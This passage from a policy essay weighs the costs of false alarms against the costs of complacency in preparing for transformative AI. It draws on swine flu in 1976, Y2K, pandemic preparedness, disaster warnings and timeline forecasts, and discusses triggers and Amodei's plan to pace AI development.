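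Germany's retreat from nuclear power illustrates how such harm can arise. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the German government immediately closed several reactors and scheduled the rest for closure. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the extra air pollution, mostly from coal plants running more, killed about 1,100 people a year. Their figure depends on how deadly each unit of pollution is and how much coal Germany would have burned anyway. Nobody can identify the people who died because of the policy. Patients who died waiting for a treatment that AI would have found would be just as hard to identify, so a government might face little pressure to lift a restriction that was doing great harm.

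### Violence and threats

A very small number of people have apparently decided to stop AI by force. In April 2026 a man threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. The fire hurt nobody. Federal prosecutors charged a 20-year-old from Texas. According to their complaint, he was carrying a document that discussed human extinction from AI and advocated killing the executives of AI companies. If he wrote it, the document is unusually direct evidence of motive. His lawyer said he had been in a mental health crisis, which may also be true.

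Wired reported that in November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors because of a threat that seemed to come from a man formerly linked to the protest group Stop AI. Stop AI said he had assaulted one of its members and made statements that led it to fear he would attack AI company employees. The group expelled him and warned the police, and no attack followed.

Other cases have a weaker connection to AI. American authorities have linked several killings between 2022 and 2025 to the Zizians, a small group whose members met partly through circles concerned about dangerous AI. The victims included a landlord in a dispute with some members, one member's parents, and a border agent at a traffic stop. Those circumstances don't suggest that the killers were trying to prevent an AI catastrophe.

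Such violence is extremely rare. If Quinnipiac's poll is right, nearly 200 million American adults are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but only a handful of people are publicly known to have made attacks or serious threats, so fear of AI is almost useless for predicting who will be violent. The cases are too few to show a trend, and companies may not disclose every threat.

Safety groups condemned the attack on Altman's home. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, confirmed that the suspect had posted in its public chat forum, said he had no role in the organisation, and banned him. Yudkowsky wants governments to ban this development, using force if necessary to enforce the ban, but has repeatedly rejected violence by individuals.

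Murdering an AI executive would barely reduce the risk of extinction and may increase it. The company would replace the executive within days and continue the same research, probably with more secrecy, and lawmakers considering limits on AI would become warier of the people asking for them. An attacker who expects extinction might reason that saving 8 billion people justifies killing one, but the attack fails even by that reasoning because it is so unlikely to save them.

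## Comparing the cost of false alarms with the cost of complacency

Anyone deciding whether to prepare for transformative AI needs to estimate how likely the danger is, how much of it a particular measure would prevent, and what would be lost by taking the measure if the danger never came. Killing an AI executive fails as a precaution because it would barely lower the risk, and many respectable precautions could fail for the same reason.

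### A threshold for preparing

Suppose a loss $L$ will occur with probability $p$. A measure against it costs $C$, causes belief-caused harm $H$, and averts a share $e$ of the loss. On average, the measure is worth taking if

$$p\,e\,L > C + H, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C+H}{eL}.$$

If $C=1$, $e=0.1$ and $L=100$, and the measure does no harm, it is worth taking when $p$ is above 10%. If it also causes harm of 2, the threshold rises to 30%. The four possible outcomes in that case are as follows.

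| Total loss | The event happens | The event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Take the measure | 93 | 3 |
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 |

If the event happens, complacency loses 100 and preparing loses 93, which is the 90 that would be lost anyway plus the 3 spent on the measure. The 3 lost in a false alarm should therefore be compared with the 7 that preparing saves. Comparing it with the full 100 makes almost any precaution look worthwhile. The measure is worth taking if the odds of the event are better than 3 to 7, which is the same 30%.

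The harm $H$ could be deaths in a preventive attack, an accident after a shortened test, lenders' losses, wages lost to early job cuts, an abandoned degree, a neglected disease or a suspended right. It often falls on people who had no part in the decision. A minister who counts only her own budget will use the 10% threshold. If $p$ is 20%, she will take the measure, even though it prevents an average loss of 2 at a total cost to everyone of 3.

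Some harms occur only in a false alarm. For example, a student who gives up a degree loses little if AI would have made the degree useless anyway. If the harm of 2 occurs only when the event doesn't happen, the threshold falls from 30% to 25%.

The probability also has to cover the same period as the measure's benefits. Someone might give transformative AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2040 but only a 15% chance by 2031. If a measure's benefits run out in 2031, the comparison should use the 15% figure.

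### When the loss is human extinction

If $L$ is the death of all 8 billion people, a measure that averts a tenth of the risk but kills 1,000 people is worth taking once $p$ exceeds one in 800,000. The threshold falls much further if $L$ includes future generations. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) cites an estimate from Nick Bostrom's essay "Astronomical Waste" that a humanity spread through space could eventually number more than $10^{23}$ lives. At that figure, the threshold for killing 1,000 people is one in ten billion billion. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would then justify a measure that killed nearly everyone alive, as long as enough people survived to rebuild.

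There is a good argument that a small chance of extinction can justify large sacrifices. If officials ignored any risk below one in a million, they would ignore a 1% risk of extinction spread evenly over a century, because it comes to about one in 3.7 million per day. They would ignore it every day for a hundred years. Any cutoff has this problem, because people can always divide a risk into smaller pieces. The danger from AI isn't small anyway, by Christiano's estimate of the takeover risk.

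The objection is that somebody can use the same arithmetic to justify any demand. Bostrom illustrated this in a 2009 dialogue called "Pascal's Mugging". An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a magical reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger keeps increasing the reward until even a minute chance that he is honest makes handing over the wallet seem worthwhile. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a chance of one in $10^{15}$ from one in $10^{20}$, yet the expected reward differs by a factor of 100,000 between the two.

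In arguments about AI, the tiny number is usually $e$, the policy's effect on the risk, rather than $p$, the probability of catastrophe. A careful person might put the chance of extinction at 5% and have no idea whether one more export rule would reduce it by a thousandth or a billionth. Arguing that the rule is justified whatever its downsides because AI might kill everyone can therefore be a Pascal's mugging, though the claim that AI might kill everyone is not one by itself.

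Barnett, who wants AI to develop faster, thinks Bostrom's huge figure doesn't apply to AI, because AI systems that killed everyone would probably build a civilisation and could spread through space themselves, whereas an asteroid might leave a dead planet. He therefore counts the loss as the 8 billion people alive today and weighs it against the lives that AI could save through better medicine. He would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point.

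If AI would have saved all of the 60 million people who die each year, delaying it by a year does as much damage as raising the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points, so Barnett is right about both of his examples. If AI would have saved only a tenth of them, each year of delay is equivalent to 0.075 points, and even his ten-year delay is worthwhile. His second example therefore depends on how quickly AI would reach patients, and Kapoor and colleagues doubt that it would do so quickly.

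The comparison also depends on a moral judgement about whether a civilisation of machines would be any consolation for the loss of humanity's future. Many people would say no, especially if the machines felt nothing. Barnett thinks this worry rests on a confusion about consciousness.

He also doubts that delay would make AI much safer, because planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer through use. That worked because people unharmed by an accident could study what went wrong. A reader commented on Barnett's essay that people also find it harder to learn from experience when change is very fast.

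### Measures that make the danger worse

The rule assumes that preparing does not change $p$, but some preparations raise it. In the example with a loss of 100, suppose $p$ is 20% and a measure would avert a tenth of the loss but also raise $p$ to 23%. The expected loss would rise from 20 to 20.7, so the measure would be harmful even if it were free.

Racing may be a measure of this kind. A government might speed up its AI programme to gain time to make its systems safe before a rival catches up, as Aschenbrenner proposed. If the rival speeds up too and the chance of extinction rises from 5% to 6%, the expected death toll rises by 80 million.

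When $L$ is vast, $C$ and $H$ are trivial by comparison, so whether to race depends almost entirely on whether racing raises or lowers $p$, which supporters and opponents of racing dispute. Saying that the stakes are too high not to race, or too high not to pause, only restates that $L$ is large. A pause could also raise $p$ if it gave the lead to a more reckless developer.

### Deciding on each measure separately

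We can't use the threshold to settle the common argument about whether governments should "take AI seriously", because different measures prepare for different events. Here are three measures, with invented numbers.

| Measure | Event it prepares for | Chance of the event | Cost plus harm | Gain if the event happens | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital rehearses working on paper | Hackers using AI shut down its computers within five years | 30% | 1 | 20 | 5% |
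| A health service closes its course for interpreters | AI interprets well in every clinic within three years | 30% | 6 | 10 | 60% |
| A government bombs a rival's data centres | The rival's AI gives it lasting military dominance within five years | 5% | 500 | 2,000 | 25% |

On average, holding the rehearsals gains 5, closing the course loses 3, and bombing the data centres loses 400. Somebody who believes these numbers should hold the rehearsals and do neither of the other two.

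Judging measures together leads to mistakes in both directions. A package of the rehearsals and the closure gains 2, so it looks worthwhile, although dropping the closure would gain 5. A sceptic who is told that "taking AI seriously" means adopting all three measures will reject them all, leaving the hospital without a plan when hackers attack.

Measures against the same loss also overlap. If one precaution has already averted half the loss, a second that averts a tenth of what remains does half as much good as it would have done alone, so the probability of the loss needed to justify it doubles.

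### Swine flu in 1976

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a flu virus related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Thirteen others fell ill with it, and blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught it. Investigators found no person-to-person spread anywhere else.

The committee that advised the Center for Disease Control (CDC) on vaccines met on 10 March. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study for the US health secretary, found that most members put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20% but didn't tell one another their figures. Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked at what point the government should stop preparing to vaccinate everybody and store the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him.

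David Sencer, the CDC's director, then wrote a memorandum that combined two decisions and treated both as urgent. The government had to decide quickly whether to order the vaccine. Manufacturers grew it in fertilised eggs, and Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, recall that the roosters were about to be slaughtered. But the government didn't need to decide in March whether to vaccinate 200 million people. President Ford announced the whole programme that month, and Congress provided $135 million.

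Vaccination began on 1 October, after a long dispute over who would pay if the vaccine hurt people. By 16 December, more than 40 million civilians had received it, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. The pandemic never came, but doctors began reporting vaccinated patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis and sometimes death, and the government suspended the programme.

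Six days later, states had reported 172 cases, 99 of them in vaccinated people, six of whom had died, according to CDC's *Guillain-Barre Syndrome* (1976). *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program, United States* (1979) describes a later nationwide search that found 1,098 cases between October and January. Of these patients, 532 had recently been vaccinated, but some would have become ill anyway. The estimated extra risk was just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, or roughly 400 cases in all. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk of death at one in 2 million, which implies about 20 deaths.

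The 1976 swine flu vaccination programme still looks defensible given the odds of a pandemic as they appeared that March. The 1968 flu pandemic killed about 100,000 Americans. If vaccination would have prevented a fifth of the deaths in a similar pandemic, then at a 2% chance of one, the programme would have saved 400 lives on average. The vaccine did harm equal to about 210 deaths, counting each non-fatal case of Guillain-Barré as half a death. On these assumptions, and ignoring financial costs, the expected benefit exceeded the harm if the chance of a pandemic was above about 1%.

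Officials couldn't have done this calculation, because they didn't know about the side effect. A trial of 5,000 people would probably have missed it, since the expected number of cases among them was only 0.05. This was a reason for Alexander's caution about injecting a whole country before the danger was visible.

The programme looks much worse by October, because eight months of searching had found no spread beyond Fort Dix. The chance of a pandemic that winter had surely fallen, perhaps below 1%. But Ford's advisers still told him that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown, which gave him no reason to change course.

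In *Reflections*, their chapter on the lessons of the affair, Neustadt and Fineberg describe how one committee member, Reuel Stallones, explained the decision. He drew a four-cell table showing whether a pandemic came and whether there was a programme, and saw avoidable harm only in the cell with a pandemic and no programme. This amounts to setting $C$ and $H$ to zero, so that any chance of a pandemic justifies vaccinating everyone.

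Neustadt and Fineberg wanted officials to list their assumptions, attach probabilities to them if possible, and have scientists from outside the field check the reasoning. If experts refused to give numbers, the health secretary should at least ask them what evidence would change their minds and what they would then believe. Officials could have ordered the vaccine at once but made its use depend on a trigger, which is an observable event, chosen in advance, that starts or stops a costly measure. The trigger could have been a second outbreak of a given size.

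Sencer had considered storing the vaccine but rejected the idea. People need two weeks to become immune, and air travellers could have carried the flu across the country in that time. A colleague also warned him how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. Sceptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have vaccinated people within two months of a second outbreak, but that might have been too slow.

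Thirty years later, Sencer and Donald Millar, who had run the programme for him, still argued that officials should do too much rather than too little when people could die. Both men had reputations to defend, and Sencer had lost his job over the affair. Their principle is a better argument for ordering the vaccine in March than for giving it to healthy people in December.

### The year 2000 problem

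Everyone agrees that the 1976 swine flu outbreak never became a pandemic, but people still disagree about whether the year 2000 problem, or Y2K, was a false alarm. Programmers had long stored years as two digits to save memory, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Many experts feared that payrolls, power grids and hospital equipment would fail on the same night.

The United States spent about $100 billion on preventing Y2K computer failures, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?* gives estimates of $300 billion to $500 billion worldwide. On 1 January 2000 a spy satellite system worked poorly for a while, some American health payments were late, and very little else went wrong.

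The committee concluded that the spending had been necessary, but the economist John Quiggin argues in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money was wasted and that most organisations should have waited to see what broke, then fixed it. His best evidence is from countries that prepared late or very little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Britain's semi-official Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy that New Year. Italy had no serious trouble, and neither did most of the small businesses and schools that had done nothing.

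The committee admitted it was surprised by how little went wrong abroad. It suggested that other countries had done a lot of work in the last two months, borrowed American tools and experience, or switched to manual operation for the night. These explanations are plausible, but they partly support Quiggin, because they suggest a later and cheaper effort would have been enough.

He also thinks people should have foreseen this. The consultancy Gartner Group had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, yet no critical system was reported to have failed that year. Quiggin concludes that the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was therefore zero. That is a little too confident, because if experts had expected three independent failures in 1999 and about six in 2000, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none in 1999.

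Stephen Horn, a congressman who oversaw the government's Y2K preparations, argued that the money can't have been wasted because private companies spent heavily too, and their boards of directors "would not permit" such waste (Computerworld, *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K*, 2000). But managers had an incentive to recommend checking everything. A manager who advised waiting would get little credit if nothing happened and might lose her job or be sued if something did. Recommending the checks was safe either way, since she could claim that a quiet New Year proved they had worked.

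Quiggin returned to the argument 25 years later in *Y2K*, and several programmers replied. One had worked on laboratory software in Queensland and found faults that would have disrupted blood tests for many patients. Another remembered filling in a compliance form for a calculator program that didn't use dates. Quiggin accepts that critical systems needed fixing, but objects to compliance work on programs like the calculator. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to, and deciding system by system would have suited both better than a campaign to make everything compliant.

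Fear of Y2K could also have done harm. According to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, Australia's Treasury thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence. But companies preparing for Y2K also replaced old computers and made their first proper lists of what they owned, which reduces the net cost of the preparations. Slate found that no government or university had since investigated whether the money was well spent.

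### Pandemic preparedness before 2020

Complacency about pandemics cost far more than either of these alarms. In 2016 an international commission organised by the US National Academy of Medicine recommended spending an extra $4.5 billion a year worldwide to prepare for pandemics. Governments spent much less. Covid-19 then led to about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, by the World Health Organization's estimate, and in 2022 the International Monetary Fund expected the lost output to reach $13.8 trillion by the end of 2024.

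Even without counting deaths, the extra spending was worthwhile if it would have averted a tenth of the lost output and the yearly chance of such a pandemic was above 0.33%, or about once in 300 years. The world had seen flu pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, so a chance that high was easy to believe.

The weak point is again $e$. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and Britain as the two countries best prepared for an epidemic, and both later had high death rates. If $4.5 billion a year would have averted only 1% of the lost output, the threshold rises to about once in 30 years, and the economic case is much less clear-cut. But some preparations would surely have helped. American officials estimated in early 2020 that the country could need 3.5 billion N95 masks in a year of severe pandemic, and the national stockpile had about 12 million unexpired ones.

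*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) describes a similar pattern in national security. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, policymakers could see many of the forces at work but failed to plan for the worst that might follow. The paper recommends that officials, whether optimistic or doubtful about AI's progress, be ready to change their plans quickly. The advice is sensible, but all the paper's examples are crises that happened. A fair test of assuming the worst would also count the dangers that governments prepared for at great expense but that never came.

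### Whether people stop listening after a false alarm

A failed warning can do harm years later if it makes people ignore the next one. Neustadt and Fineberg feared that whenever the CDC proposed something new, critics would accuse it of crying wolf. In 2009, when a different swine flu did cause a pandemic, the vaccine specialist William Schaffner spoke of a "lingering concern from 1976", according to Relias Media's *Foul spirit of '76 haunts H1N1 response*. He was describing concern about Guillain-Barré syndrome, so people were remembering harm from the vaccine rather than a pandemic that hadn't come.

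American tornado warnings are useful for studying false alarms because about three-quarters of them are false. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compared areas with different false alarm rates from 1986 onwards. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed between 12% and 29% more people. However, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (*Cry Wolf Effect?*, 2019) surveyed people in the south-eastern states and found that a county's actual false alarm rate didn't predict whether they took shelter. Residents didn't know the rate and thought warnings were more accurate than they are. Those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to act.

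These results may conflict less than they seem to. If 80% of people normally take shelter and all the deaths are among the rest, a fall to 74% would raise deaths by about 30%, and a survey could easily miss a change that small. People may also act differently in a storm than they say they do.

Even a real effect of this size may not justify fewer warnings. Suppose 40 storms look dangerous and 10 of them produce tornadoes. Forecasters who warn about all 40 catch every tornado, while those who warn about only the worst 15 might catch 7. If 80% of people shelter when warnings are rare, frequent warnings still protect more people as long as more than 56% shelter.

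Evacuations are more worrying because they require much more effort than spending a few minutes in a cellar. *Behavioral Fatigue* describes many reports of people dying in wildfires, hurricanes and mudslides because they had grown tired of evacuating for nothing. They may have been exhausted rather than sceptical. In Carnation, where the town's warning siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake, a resident told Nautilus that she would now wait and try to find out whether an alarm was real. Stopping an AI project or retraining for another career is more like an evacuation than a trip to the cellar, so people may quickly tire of being asked to do either.

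Governments, like the public, can lose interest in preparing. In 2009 France ordered 94 million doses of swine flu vaccine and used only about 6 million, because the pandemic was mild and few people wanted it. The health minister faced years of ridicule. France's state stockpile of surgical masks then shrank from about a billion to 117 million by early 2020. Budget cuts and a decision to make employers buy their own masks contributed, but the ridicule of the last minister to prepare thoroughly probably did too.

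Fear of a false alarm can lead to deaths. In 1985 Colombian officials hesitated to evacuate the towns below the volcano Nevado del Ruiz, partly because an unnecessary evacuation would have been expensive and unpopular. Mudflows then killed about 23,000 people. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* points out that missed eruptions can also destroy trust in the authorities for a long time. By contrast, French officials evacuated more than 70,000 people from around La Soufrière in Guadeloupe in 1976. No major eruption followed, but later assessments found the decision justified.

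In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would misuse it. It released the model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse, and critics have cited the episode ever since as proof that AI companies exaggerate. The episode is poor evidence about the far more capable models of 2026.

Research on eruption warnings suggests that people lose trust fastest when they take an alert as a yes-or-no prediction, and that forecasters can stay credible by being open about uncertainty. A forecaster who gives each of ten dangers a 40% chance should expect about six not to happen, and would do well to say so in advance.

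## Measures that make sense on both early and late timelines

People who think transformative AI has a 40% chance of arriving within five years need some robust measures, meaning actions worth taking whether it arrives early or late. For example, a hospital can practise working on paper, because hackers, storms and faulty software updates can shut down its computers whatever happens to AI.

### Five measures under three futures

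Suppose a government can afford only one of the five measures below. The scores are invented, and are net of each measure's cost and any harm caused by expecting transformative AI.

| Measure | Early arrival (40%) | Late arrival (35%) | No arrival (25%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup systems for hospitals and power grids | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4.9 |
| A public team that tests AI models | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4.0 |
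| Military-grade security at AI laboratories, starting now | 10 | −2 | −4 | 2.3 |
| A ten-year programme to train AI safety researchers | 0 | 9 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Closing training courses for interpreters and radiologists | 2 | −4 | −6 | −2.1 |

Early arrival is the most likely outcome, so a government that plans only for the most likely date will choose military-grade security. On average, this security does less than half as much good as the backup systems. It becomes the best choice only if the chance of early arrival exceeds about 64%, assuming the relative odds of late arrival and no arrival stay the same.

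The training programme achieves nothing if AI arrives early, so it isn't robust. But a government with more money should probably fund it alongside the backup systems, because it does the most good if AI arrives late, and a set of measures can be robust even if some of the measures in it aren't.

Officials can find measures that make sense on both timelines by asking what besides transformative AI could cause the same loss. Much of the danger to power grids and hospitals comes from AI that their operators already use, so safeguards against it are useful on either timeline. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. Officials can also do now only the part of a measure that makes sense on both timelines, such as ordering a vaccine without yet using it.

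### Clark's "no regret" policies

In *Import AI 405* (March 2025), Clark sorted AI policies by the timelines on which they would help. He expected powerful AI to arrive soon, probably during the then-current presidential term, but so far he had recommended only what he called "no regret" actions, which he thought would also be useful if it came in 2030, 2035 or 2040. These were independent testing of AI, better government monitoring of the economy, investment in chip factories and electricity, and better security at leading AI companies.

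Clark didn't discuss what would happen if the AI never came, and people could then regret some of these policies. Households could spend decades paying for power stations that nobody needs. More chips might also help companies build dangerous systems before anyone knows how to control them. Testing and economic monitoring are safer because governments can use both to deal with existing AI.

If powerful AI arrived in late 2026 or 2027, Clark thought these policies would almost certainly not be enough. He gave three examples of stronger measures that people might regret if it came later:

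- Extreme security at laboratories would make work there unpleasant and slow down research. Companies might eventually abandon it and end up less secure.
- Mandatory testing by outsiders before release would also slow development and could provoke a backlash, as a proposed California law had done in 2024.
- Dramatic demonstrations of how people could misuse AI might persuade politicians to act. But they might also give criminals ideas, or make people ignore later warnings if the misuse never happened.

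Mandatory testing of AI models looks less likely to be regretted now than it did in March 2025. Models have become far more capable since then, so a failure could do more damage. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants Congress to require testing for the strongest models, which would limit it to a few companies and make it much cheaper.

### Planning for a range of dates

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years, and many of them are very uncertain themselves.

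Ord's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and is a prominent believer in short timelines. In the 2026 forecast that Ord describes, Kokotajlo thought AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was most likely to arrive in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

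This forecast gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. A government that prepared only for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong period.

Ord warns ministers that uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive doesn't entitle them to believe whichever date suits them. A mayor told that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't ignore the risk just because it probably won't erupt. Waiting for experts to agree won't work either, because they may not agree until it is too late to do much.

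Long projects can be worth starting even if transformative AI might arrive before they have an effect. Ord thinks a book takes about five years to have an effect, and that there is about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI arriving in that time. A new book therefore has about 80% of the expected value it would have if he ignored AI. If the chance were 60%, the book would keep only 40% of that value, but it could still be better than a quick project that does a third as much good. Many projects also start helping before they are finished, so a research group that will do its best work in 2032 may still publish something useful in 2028.

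A later arrival would also happen in a different world. By 2035, other companies might lead the field, China might make its own advanced chips, and voters might demand much stricter rules. Ord therefore advises people preparing for late arrival not to rely too heavily on the politicians and companies that matter today. He thinks most governments prepare too little for early arrival, and that people who work on AI risk may prepare too little for late arrival.

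### The case for concentrating on early arrival

Even someone who is very unsure when transformative AI will arrive might put most of their effort into preparing for early arrival. If it arrives soon, few people will have prepared, so each person who did could make a large difference. A fast transition also leaves less time to notice and correct mistakes, which makes a takeover more likely. Work aimed at 2040 can often wait until 2030, but work needed in 2026 can't be put off.

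Suppose a year of safety work does three times as much good if AI arrives early as if it arrives late. Preparing for early arrival is then the better use of that year if the chance of early arrival is above 25%. If the work does only one and a half times as much good, the threshold is 40%. Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year falls between these thresholds.

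Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) challenges the assumption that work aimed at early timelines does much more good than work aimed at later ones. With more time, people who worry about AI can raise money, train researchers and understand the problem better. The benefit of preventing a takeover also depends on how good the future would be without one. Two Forethought researchers each estimated how much better that future would be if AI fully automated AI research by 2035 rather than by 2027. One judged it would be worth 29% more, and the other 54%. They thought later arrival would make extreme concentration of power less likely, up to a point, but that by 2045 greater Chinese influence would outweigh this advantage.

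By these estimates, lowering the takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario does as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may achieve that larger reduction. Funders may do more good by preparing for dates closer to 2035, since a new organisation needs time to spend a large grant well. For people trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover, Forethought tentatively recommends planning for even later dates.

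The researchers call many of their numbers guesses and say they could have reached a different ranking on another day. Their early scenario is now only about a year away, so a student who begins a doctorate today can't do much about it, though a skilled security engineer might. The disagreement therefore matters most to people who could do either kind of work, and they should ask how much they personally could finish in a year.

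### Triggers

Some measures are too costly to start now but would be essential if AI advanced quickly. Governments and companies can prepare these measures now and make their use depend on a trigger. They have to specify the triggering event, who decides whether it has happened, and what must follow.

Anthropic adopted something close to two triggers in November 2026. After training any model that advances the frontier of AI capabilities, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research to make later models more capable. It also delayed the main training of its next model from November until at least January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also wants a law with a stricter trigger.

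| Trigger | Event | Who decides | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's waiting period | A new model advances the frontier | Anthropic | A 14-day wait before the model helps to improve its successors |
| Anthropic's January decision | Safety and security progress is unsatisfactory | Anthropic | A longer delay before training |
| Amodei's proposed law | A model reaches a capability threshold without matching safeguards | A government agency | The agency blocks training or release |

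Anthropic's waiting period has a clear consequence, but the company itself decides whether a model has advanced the frontier. The January decision is barely a trigger, because "satisfied" could mean almost anything. OpenAI's monitoring alarm, with its 30-minute limit, is much more specific.

A trigger can fire too late if AI progress speeds up. Suppose it fires when a model reaches a certain level of hacking ability, and models become dangerous at four times that level. If this ability doubles every six months, the trigger gives a year's warning. Testers need two months to confirm the result and an agency needs four more to act, which leaves six months to spare. If progress becomes twice as fast, the warning shrinks to six months, and the agency acts just as the danger begins.

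The agency could lower the threshold, but it would then stop more harmless models. It could also make the restriction automatic and spend the four months deciding whether to lift it. That is safer if progress is fast, but each false alarm would delay companies by months.

The choice of test also affects when a trigger fires. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily checked answers, according to Kapoor and colleagues. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. A trigger based on tasks with easily checked answers could fire long before one based on whole research projects. Using both would give an early warning and, later, stronger evidence for a drastic measure.

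People who have committed to act when a trigger is met may change the trigger just as it is about to be met. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training under certain conditions. It calls its new waiting period an experiment, and could lengthen, shorten or abandon it. Some changes are sensible, because a test can become obsolete. A company could make changes harder to abuse by announcing each one six months before it takes effect, or by requiring an outside evaluator to agree.

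Triggers can also end measures. A law that restricts large training runs could expire after two years unless an independent body finds that specific dangers remain, so officials would have to justify keeping their powers.

### Amodei's plan to pace AI development

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law. A newsletter article, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), explains that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, not only when they release it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine their models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies,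 much as examiners do in banks.

Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Finally, an agency could block models that crossed capability thresholds without adequate safeguards. Amodei considered limiting the computing power companies use for research, but now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer.

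The plan could reduce the harm from skipping safeguards, because a company that tests its models for two months loses much less if its American rivals must do the same. The plan would also restrict companies less if AI progress stalled, because few models would cross the thresholds. Companies would then lose little besides the cost of the assessments. By contrast, a fixed three-year pause would delay AI's benefits for three years even if the danger never came.

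But Parekh notes that the power to block training is close to a licensing system. A government could misuse that power against a company it dislikes. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. That would help, especially if companies could appeal to a court.

Some critics think the plan is far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and says Anthropic is offering to slow down to 85. He supposes that six more generations of models might separate the start of runaway self-improvement from extreme danger, in which case fourteen days for each generation would add only 84 days.

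In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making superintelligence very safe requires many years of slower progress. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

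Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If each 90-day wait delayed the next model by the full 90 days, two to four waits would use up that lead. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could continue with older models. Still, a purely American slowdown that lasted for years would give up the lead that Amodei wants to keep. His plan also includes tighter export controls on China. Chinese leaders might see the combination as an attempt to keep them behind and speed up in response.

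### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, accuses Amodei of attempting regulatory capture, in which companies turn the rules that should restrain them to their own advantage. Sacks argues that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that these costs would cripple the many small, customised models that businesses use (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

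Fixed compliance costs favour large companies. A cost of $50 million a year is 0.5% of revenue for a company with $10 billion, but 25% for a challenger with $200 million. However, Amodei's rules wouldn't apply to most small models, so Sacks's objection is much stronger for a new company that is about to reach the frontier. Exempting that company would spare it the cost but leave its models untested, even though they might be as dangerous as its rivals'.

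Anthropic's own sacrifices are some evidence that Amodei is sincere. The company has delayed its next model, paused the general release of new frontier models, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. But its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day he announced these steps, so investors evidently didn't expect them to ruin the company.

Whatever Amodei really wants, legislators can publicly fund the evaluators, subsidise testing for new companies, and let people outside the industry set the thresholds. Noah (2026) takes roughly this view in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*. He calls it foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules.

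### The July letter from AI employees

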